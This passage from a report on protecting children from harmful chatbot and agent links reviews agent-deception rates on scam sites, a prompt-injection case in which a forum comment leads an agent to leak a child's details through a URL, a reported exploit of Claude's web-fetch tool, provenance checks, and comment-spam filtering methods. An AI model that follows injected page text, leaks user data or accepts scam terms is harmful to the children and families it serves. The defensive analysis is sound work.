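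Six recent models were deceived on between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the sites. They went along with 28% of scams that asked for payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This is fairly reassuring if a child's agent has no way to pay, but less so if a parent's card is saved in the account.

In 45% of the cases where the agents were deceived, they had noted a specific risk before going ahead. Some treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site added. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them.

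Adding a short warning to the user's request that some sites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by three points. A provider could add this warning to every request from a minor's account, so the child wouldn't have to.

Asking the models directly about each site causes more false alarms. They wrongly labeled between 0% and 9% of 53 legitimate sites as scams. A false-alarm rate of several percent would be too high for checking every homework link, but reasonable for a check just before an agent pays or enters a password.

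Hiding the URL from the agents changed the deception rate by only two percentage points, so they were relying almost entirely on the page's content. A separate check of the URL could therefore catch sites that these agents miss. The researchers also made sure that each site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and they had to add one to about half of the sites, so real scams may offer fewer clues.

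### Checking where an address came from

A provenance check ignores a site's reputation and looks at how the agent got the exact URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one version:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. Before an agent fetches a URL automatically, the software looks for that exact URL in the crawler's records.
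3. If it is there, the agent can open the page.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

In the forum example, the thread would probably pass the check because a crawler could have found it, so the agent would still read the hostile comment. The address containing Maya's name and school should fail because no public page had linked to it before her agent put it together, so the check would block the leak the comment was written to cause.

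OpenAI chose exact URLs over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list causes frequent false alarms. By March 2026, similar protection covered page visits in Atlas and in ChatGPT's Deep Research, where it also covered searches.

OpenAI says the check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL. It does not guarantee that "the content of a web page is trustworthy" or that "browsing is safe in every possible sense".

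According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only URLs that have already appeared in a user's message, a search result, a page it fetched earlier or the output of certain other tools, so it can't open an address it has made up. The documentation warns of "residual risk". Developers can also restrict the tool to chosen domains, which would work as an allowlist for younger children.

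Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks such attacks, reported in July that a researcher had found a way to extract personal details through the web-fetching tool in Claude's chat app. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches.

### What provenance checks do for each type of link

The two checks give different results for the four types of harmful link. The table shows what the published rules imply, since neither company reports catch rates.

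| Link type | OpenAI: has a crawler seen this exact URL? | Anthropic: was it already in the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious | Passes if the crawler has recorded the page | Passes if a search returned it or the user pasted it |
| Newly registered | Stopped until the crawler finds the page | Passes if a search returned it or the user pasted it |
| Invented | Stopped, unless somebody has since put up a page that the crawler found | Stopped if the model wrote it, but passes if the user pasted it |
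| Unsuitable but not malicious | Passes if the crawler has recorded the page | Passes if a search returned it or the user pasted it |

Both rules should stop most invented addresses, but a pupil could accidentally bypass Anthropic's. If another chatbot writes `volcano-facts-for-kids.example` and the pupil pastes it into Claude, the address comes from the user, so the rule would allow it. An existence check would still stop it while nobody owned the domain.

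OpenAI's rule may also stop many short-lived phishing pages, since one that lasts ten minutes could disappear before the crawler finds it. A phishing page that stays up long enough to enter an index can pass, like the fake Wells Fargo login that Perplexity retrieved. Pornography sites and self-harm forums can easily pass both checks, because many are public and have been online for years. A provider therefore also needs a blocklist and a category filter.

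OpenAI's check is likely to wrongly flag different pages than a blocklist does. A teacher's worksheet on a file-sharing service often has a long private address that no crawler has seen, as does a page inside a school's homework portal. The check would treat these links as unverified, even though they may be safer than most links a pupil opens. OpenAI doesn't publish how often this happens.

### A warning that a child can dismiss

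OpenAI shows a warning titled "Check this link is safe" for unverified links. It displays the address, with a notice that the link may share data from the conversation and advice to "make sure you trust it before proceeding". The user can copy the link or open it.

An adult may be able to judge whether a long query string contains something private, though many would struggle, and few children can read one. A ten-year-old asked to make this security decision also has a strong reason to press "open", since they need the page for their homework.

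The evidence on whether adults heed warnings is mixed. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the vast majority of people heeded browsers' warnings about malicious sites, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes "permission overload", in which people approve an agent's requests by habit. Both can be true, because a full-page malware warning is rare and alarming, while an agent may ask for permission many times in one task. A warning about a teacher's worksheet is more like one of those frequent requests. Neither source tested children.

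OpenAI's software can already send the agent to another site, which is a better option for most homework. On a minor's account, it could do this every time and let only a parent or teacher use the "open" button. OpenAI doesn't mention treating teenagers differently in its description of the check.

Some agents ask for approval far less often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what companies disclose about their agents, contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which asks before sensitive operations, with Comet, which continues on its own once started. With fewer requests, people click through fewer of them out of habit, but they also have fewer chances to stop a mistake.

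### Settings that restrict agents on minors' accounts

ChatGPT's parental controls have the clearest settings. Parents can turn off the cloud browser and "Codex network access", which lets code run by ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, contact websites and other online services. Both are on by default, and turning off only network access leaves the browser running.

The switches work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Either can unlink them at any time, though the parent gets a notification if the teenager does.

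Many parents will probably leave both settings on. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* says parents can probably ignore the two switches for now, because the reviewer doesn't expect most teenagers to use ChatGPT Work. That may be right about current use, but if the settings stay on, a teenager who discovers the agent will have it with full web access. A family loses little by turning both off if nobody is using them.

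Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, tells parents that the same menu has controls for the Atlas browser. OpenAI's current help page doesn't list any, so parents would need to check the menu on the child's own account.

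## Which assumptions of comment-spam filtering hold for chatbot links

For more than twenty years, website owners have screened links in text they didn't write. Comment spam is unwanted advertising that people or programs post on blogs, forums and guestbooks, usually with links to the spammer's own sites. The methods for filtering it need few resources and are well tested, so a chatbot provider could reasonably start from them. However, they rely on assumptions about spammers and readers that may not be true of chatbots and children. The filtering studies in this section used automated tests and data from Twitter users of all ages. Only the surveys on trust and reporting involved children.

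### How sites filter comment spam

Many comment spammers posted links more to raise their sites' search rankings than to attract readers. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced nofollow, a label that blog software could add to links in comments so that Google wouldn't count them in its rankings. Hicks (2005), in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*, reported that Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and the blog-software company Six Apart also supported it. The spam continued, and according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*, most comments on Google's own blog for site owners were off-topic or spam. Nofollow wouldn't help with chatbot links, because a link in a private chat doesn't affect rankings and an attacker profits when somebody opens it.

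Shared lists of spammed domains are closer to Safe Browsing. SURBL and URIBL, the best known, collect domains that appear in the text of spam emails. A filter that finds the made-up link `http://shop.cheap-skins.example/offer` checks it with URIBL as follows:

1. It shortens the host name to the registrable domain, `cheap-skins.example`.
2. It looks up `cheap-skins.example.multi.uribl.com` in the Domain Name System.
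3. If the domain is listed, the reply is a special numerical address, such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number shows which of URIBL's lists it is on. Otherwise the reply is that the name doesn't exist.

URIBL aims for no false alarms on its main list. To list domains sooner, it also runs a riskier automated list that includes very young domains seen in email, and sells a list of domains it expects to appear in spam soon. SURBL's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that some internet providers replace the "doesn't exist" reply to a DNS lookup with an address of their own, which makes filters flag legitimate sites.

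Akismet, a service that comes with the blogging software WordPress, pools reports from site owners. Its servers check each new comment, and owners can mark spam that Akismet missed or harmless comments that it wrongly flagged. Those marks train both a filter for the owner's site and a shared filter for everyone. The company keeps the two separate partly so that spammers can't easily mislead the shared filter with false reports. It claims 99.99% accuracy, but that figure doesn't give the catch rate or the false alarm rate.

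A moderation queue adds human judgement. WordPress' *Comment moderation* explains that an owner can hold every comment for approval, or only suspicious ones, such as those with many links. A plugin for the forum software Discourse instead checks posts after they are published. It sends new posts to Akismet every ten minutes, deletes any that Akismet flags as spam, and lets staff restore posts deleted by mistake. Google's *Simplified Chinese blog* (2007) advised owners who couldn't monitor their comments to consider switching them off.

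### An early attempt to reuse a list

In November 2006, Chris (2006) asked SURBL's mailing list about using SURBL data to screen guestbook entries. Jeff Chan of SURBL advised against it because guestbook spammers and email spammers might be different people. Michael Renzmann, who was writing a spam filter for websites, then tested the idea. He collected the domains from spam posts that two sites had blocked, removed the well-known ones, and checked the remaining 854 against 14 lists.

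SURBL did best, recognising 139 domains (16%). A list that Renzmann believed was made for website spam recognised seven. Another participant's service recognised 789, but these included an Italian radio station and Indiana University, so it would have caused many false alarms. Renzmann concluded that 16% wasn't enough to justify the extra load on SURBL's servers. A blocklist that works well for its original purpose can therefore do poorly when used for a similar one.

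### Two studies of links on Twitter

Grier, Thomas and colleagues (2010) studied in *@spam* whether blocklists could protect Twitter, where a link can reach thousands of people in minutes. Thomas (2013) gives the details in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*. Over a month in early 2010, the researchers collected more than 200 million tweets and opened 25 million links. They repeatedly checked the final pages against Safe Browsing, URIBL and Joewein, another list of spammed domains. The lists eventually flagged 8% of the links, mostly as scams. A researcher who opened a random sample of links by hand found that 26% led to spam, so the lists had caught just under a third of the spam.

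Most listings also came after the tweet:

| List | Flagged tweets posted before the listing | Average delay for those tweets |
|---|---|---|
| URIBL | 73% | 22 days |
| Joewein | 97% | 4 days |
| Safe Browsing, malware | 92% | 25 days |
| Safe Browsing, phishing | 98% | 9 days |

The Safe Browsing rows understate that list's performance, because Twitter was already using it to block links and the study included only links that got through. In a sample of 20,000 spam links, 80% of clicks came within a day of posting and 90% within two days. The study, *@spam*, concludes in its abstract that more than 90% of visitors see a page before a blocklist includes it. This seems too high for URIBL, which had already listed the domains in 27% of the spam tweets it flagged. Oliver, Ke and colleagues (2014) later used 500 million tweets from a two-week period to dispute the claim that blocklists are ineffective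 on Twitter. Some of them worked for Trend Micro, a security company with an interest in the result.

Grier, Ma and colleagues (2011) tried to avoid the delay with Monarch, which they describe in *Design and Evaluation of a Real-Time URL Spam Filtering Service*. They designed it so that any website could send it a link and get a verdict within seconds. A browser on a rented server opens the link, follows any redirects, and records the page's text, its behaviour and every address it contacts. A classifier then scores these features.

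Thomas reports that Monarch caught 82% of spam in tests and wrongly flagged 0.87% of harmless links. At those rates, in the earlier example where 100 of 100,000 links are harmful, it would stop 82 harmful links and about 870 harmless ones. The median check took 5.5 seconds, nearly all spent waiting for the network. Screening 15 million links a day would have cost about $22,750 a month, or five cents per 1,000 links. However, the researchers' examples of Twitter spam came from blocklists, so spam that was on no blocklist counted as harmless.

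The most important result for chatbots is how badly the classifier did on spam from a different source:

| Trained on | Twitter spam missed | Email spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter spam | 22% | 88% |
| Email spam | 99% | 4% |

Thomas attributes this to different groups of spammers with different habits. A filter trained on either kind would probably do badly on chatbot links too, at least until the provider trained it on bad links from its own chatbot. It would also need regular retraining, because Monarch's errors increased over 20 days without retraining.

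### The argument for reuse

The case for using these methods on chatbot links rests on six premises, all roughly true of comment spam:

1. A hostile author chose the link.
2. The same link appears in many places, so one report protects other people.
3. The link already works when somebody posts it.
4. The site can hold the post back or delete it later.
5. Readers and site owners report bad links.
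6. Readers distrust links from strangers.

#### A hostile author chose the link

A spammer leaves evidence besides the link, such as a new account, gibberish text or the same comment on hundreds of blogs, whereas a chatbot writes equally fluent prose around good and bad links. Some bad links involve no malice, as when a model invents a domain. Others come indirectly from an attacker, for example one who planted a scam in the training text or in a page the chatbot retrieved.

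Twitter could remove accounts that posted spam. In a later sample of spam accounts that Twitter eventually suspended, Thomas found that 77% were suspended within a day of their first tweet. A chatbot provider can't remove the source of bad links in this way, because its own model produces both the bad links and the good ones.

Losing information about the comment and its sender may not matter much for a filter that examines only the link and its page. Adding details of the account and the tweet to Monarch left its accuracy at about 94%, possibly because many spammers used hijacked accounts that looked normal. This premise therefore fails for many chatbot links, but the failure mainly weakens filters like Akismet that also examine the comment and its sender.

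#### The same link appears in many places

Pooled reporting works only if links recur. Suppose each child who opens a bad link has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* children open the same link, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^*n*

If each child who opens a bad link has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 10% when ten children open the link, 63% when 100 do, and nearly 100% when 1,000 do. On average, the first report comes after about 100 children have opened the link. If 1,000 children each open a different bad link instead, about ten of the links get reported, and those reports don't help block the other 990.

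Models from different companies often write the same memorised scam links, as Chen and colleagues found with coding requests. Some invented domains recur too, such as an imitation of the Turkish postal marketplace that two models produced. But a chatbot words its answers differently each time and may invent an address that it never writes again.

*Boosting URL detection with syntactic features in spam emails* describes spammers who now generate a new random path for each link, which makes lists of exact addresses less effective. Their software often leaves a recognisable pattern in those addresses that a filter can look for. Addresses that a chatbot invents may also follow patterns, such as a brand name plus "login", but so do many real addresses.

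Chatbot links are also harder for outsiders to see than links on Twitter. Grier and colleagues could collect millions of tweets because Twitter offered a public feed. Chatbot conversations are private, so outside researchers and list-makers mostly see links from prompts they wrote themselves. Only the provider can count how often its chatbot gives a link to real users.

#### The link already works when somebody posts it

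Monarch has to open a page to check it, so it relies on spammers having little reason to advertise pages that don't exist. When a chatbot invents a domain, Monarch has nothing to open until someone registers it, which may be weeks after the chatbot's answer.

The premise mostly holds for links from a search, but less well for memorised links, because some of the scam sites in a model's training data have since disappeared. Checking a link once was not enough even on Twitter, which at the time of the 2010 study checked links only when users posted them. A malicious link that passed stayed up even after Safe Browsing had listed it.

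#### The site can hold the post back or delete it later

A moderator can take an hour to approve a comment, but a pupil won't wait that long for a chatbot's answer. Chatbots usually display text as the model writes it, so human approval of each answer is impractical. Holding only the answers with several links wouldn't work either, because Google's AI answers on the children's test accounts averaged 7.7 links each.

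The assumption that links can be checked automatically is easier to keep. Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* describes a system that stops some spam before it enters the network and also runs slower checks. A chatbot provider could do much the same by showing the text at once and making each link clickable only after a fast check. Even a check that visits the linked page, as Monarch does, would often be fast enough at five or six seconds.

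When a blog owner deletes a comment, it disappears for every reader. A chatbot provider can also delete a link later, but only from its own saved chats, and it can't undo what an agent did on the linked page.

#### Readers and site owners report bad links

Comment-spam filtering can rely on a blog owner who reads the comments and wants a clean site. In a private chat, the child is often the only person who sees the link. In the Common Sense Media survey, only a third of the children who had received something unsuitable from a chatbot told a trusted adult, and even then the provider may not have been told.

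Rojas (2026), in *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*, reports that British teenagers in a survey of more than 6,000 rely heavily on their parents when something goes wrong online. But a child has to notice a problem before asking a parent for help, and a copied login page can take a password and then send the visitor to the real site with no sign of trouble.

Surveys miss such cases for the same reason. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) draws partly on passive measurement of children's online activity. Researchers could use a similar method to count the chatbot links children open and check where those links lead.

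Comment filters also depend on people to correct false alarms. In WordPress, caught spam normally stays in a folder for 15 days, according to Akismet, so a site owner can restore a harmless comment. A chatbot that silently drops a link gives no one a similar chance to restore it. A provider could have its staff review a sample of the domains it removes, without showing them the conversations.

#### Readers distrust links from strangers

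People can ignore a pharmacy advert under a blog post about gardening, but a child who asks a chatbot for three good websites expects links and has little reason to suspect any of them.

Young children may also trust the source. *Children's Trust in Technology* (Girouard and Gelman, Joan Ganz Cooney Center, 2026) reports that by age 7, children say they prefer smart devices to parents, teachers and friends as a source of facts. A stated preference about facts doesn't show that children would type a password into a page a chatbot recommended. Internet Matters (2025) found that many children value chatbots' instant answers especially when no teacher or parent is available, which is also when neither can check a link for them.

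Older children describe themselves as more careful. In the Google survey, 77% of the teenagers said they always or often consider whether they can trust what they find online. Their answers were self-reported and covered online content in general. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether children recognise a phishing link from a chatbot.

Twitter offers indirect evidence that people click spam links more often when they trust the sender. About 0.13% of the people exposed to a spam link there clicked it, almost a hundred times the rate for email spam. Thomas found that 84% of the spamming accounts appeared to have been hijacked from real people, whose followers had chosen to hear from them. Other differences between tweets and emails could explain some of the gap, but children probably click links they requested at least as often as adults click spam.

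### What a provider can do that a blog owner couldn't

The best reply to these objections is that a provider has far more control than a blog owner. It sees every link its chatbot writes, in every conversation, and can change future answers as well as saved ones. It could use this control in four steps:

1. Record each domain the chatbot writes and the date it first appeared.
2. Re-check those domains regularly against blocklists and registration records.
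3. Put a domain on a withdrawn list if a blocklist adds it, if somebody registers it after the chatbot first wrote it, or if a report about it proves correct.
4. Remove withdrawn links from new answers, and from saved chats whenever a user opens them.

This makes up for much of what private conversations hide and lets one family's report protect every user of the chatbot. The provider also needs far fewer reports than a blog does, because it can find many bad links by re-checking them. A report should lead to a check instead of an automatic block, or pupils could get their school's homework site blocked as a prank.

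Withdrawing a link comes too late for most people who have already received it. If children click as quickly as Twitter users did, four in five clicks come within a day, and a pupil doing homework may well click within a minute. The main benefit is that the chatbot stops giving the same link to other children, so withdrawal helps a great deal with a scam link that a model repeats every day but very little with an address it writes once.

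No provider appears to have publicly described re-checking links in old chats, so it is unknown whether any does.

### How long to keep the links, and what they reveal

A provider that deleted its records after a week would miss many late listings. In the Twitter study, two of the four lists had an average delay of more than three weeks. Invented domains can take longer. In the five cases where Unit 42's models wrote a name before an attacker registered it, the gap was 23 to 51 days. Keeping records for 30 days would have covered only one of the five, while keeping them for 90 days would have covered them all.

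Keeping a list of domains for 90 days is very different from keeping children's conversations for 90 days. What the provider has to store depends on what it wants to do:

| Purpose | What the provider must keep | Risk to a child's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check links | Domain and date first written, with no account | Low |
| Remove links from saved chats | The withdrawn list, plus chats the user has already chosen to save | Little beyond that of the saved chats |
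| Warn children who opened a bad link | Which account opened which link, and when | High |

The last kind of record could show that a particular 14-year-old had opened the page of a sexual-health clinic or a suicide-prevention charity. A safer design would keep the history on the child's device, where the app could check it against the withdrawn list and show a warning without telling the provider. On a shared family computer, other people might see the warning, so it should name the threat but not the page's subject. An automatic alert to parents would have the same problem.

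Full addresses are riskier to keep than registered domains because paths and subdomains can reveal private details such as account numbers. In the 2006 discussion that Chris began, Chan gave this as one reason SURBL listed only registered domains. Hashing the addresses wouldn't remove this risk, because anyone who suspected that a certain page was in the records could hash its address and look for a match.

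Storing only the domain is too coarse for shared platforms such as free website builders, where many unrelated sites can share one domain. A reasonable compromise would be to store the full address only if a public search index already contains it, and otherwise just the domain. The provider would then lack the full addresses of some private file-sharing links, which are among the most likely to identify a child.

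Providers could also share their lists of withdrawn links, as websites share reports through Akismet. A report to one provider could then protect children who use another, and the shared list wouldn't need to include conversations. Providers should keep invented domains that nobody has registered off any public version, because attackers would learn which names to buy.
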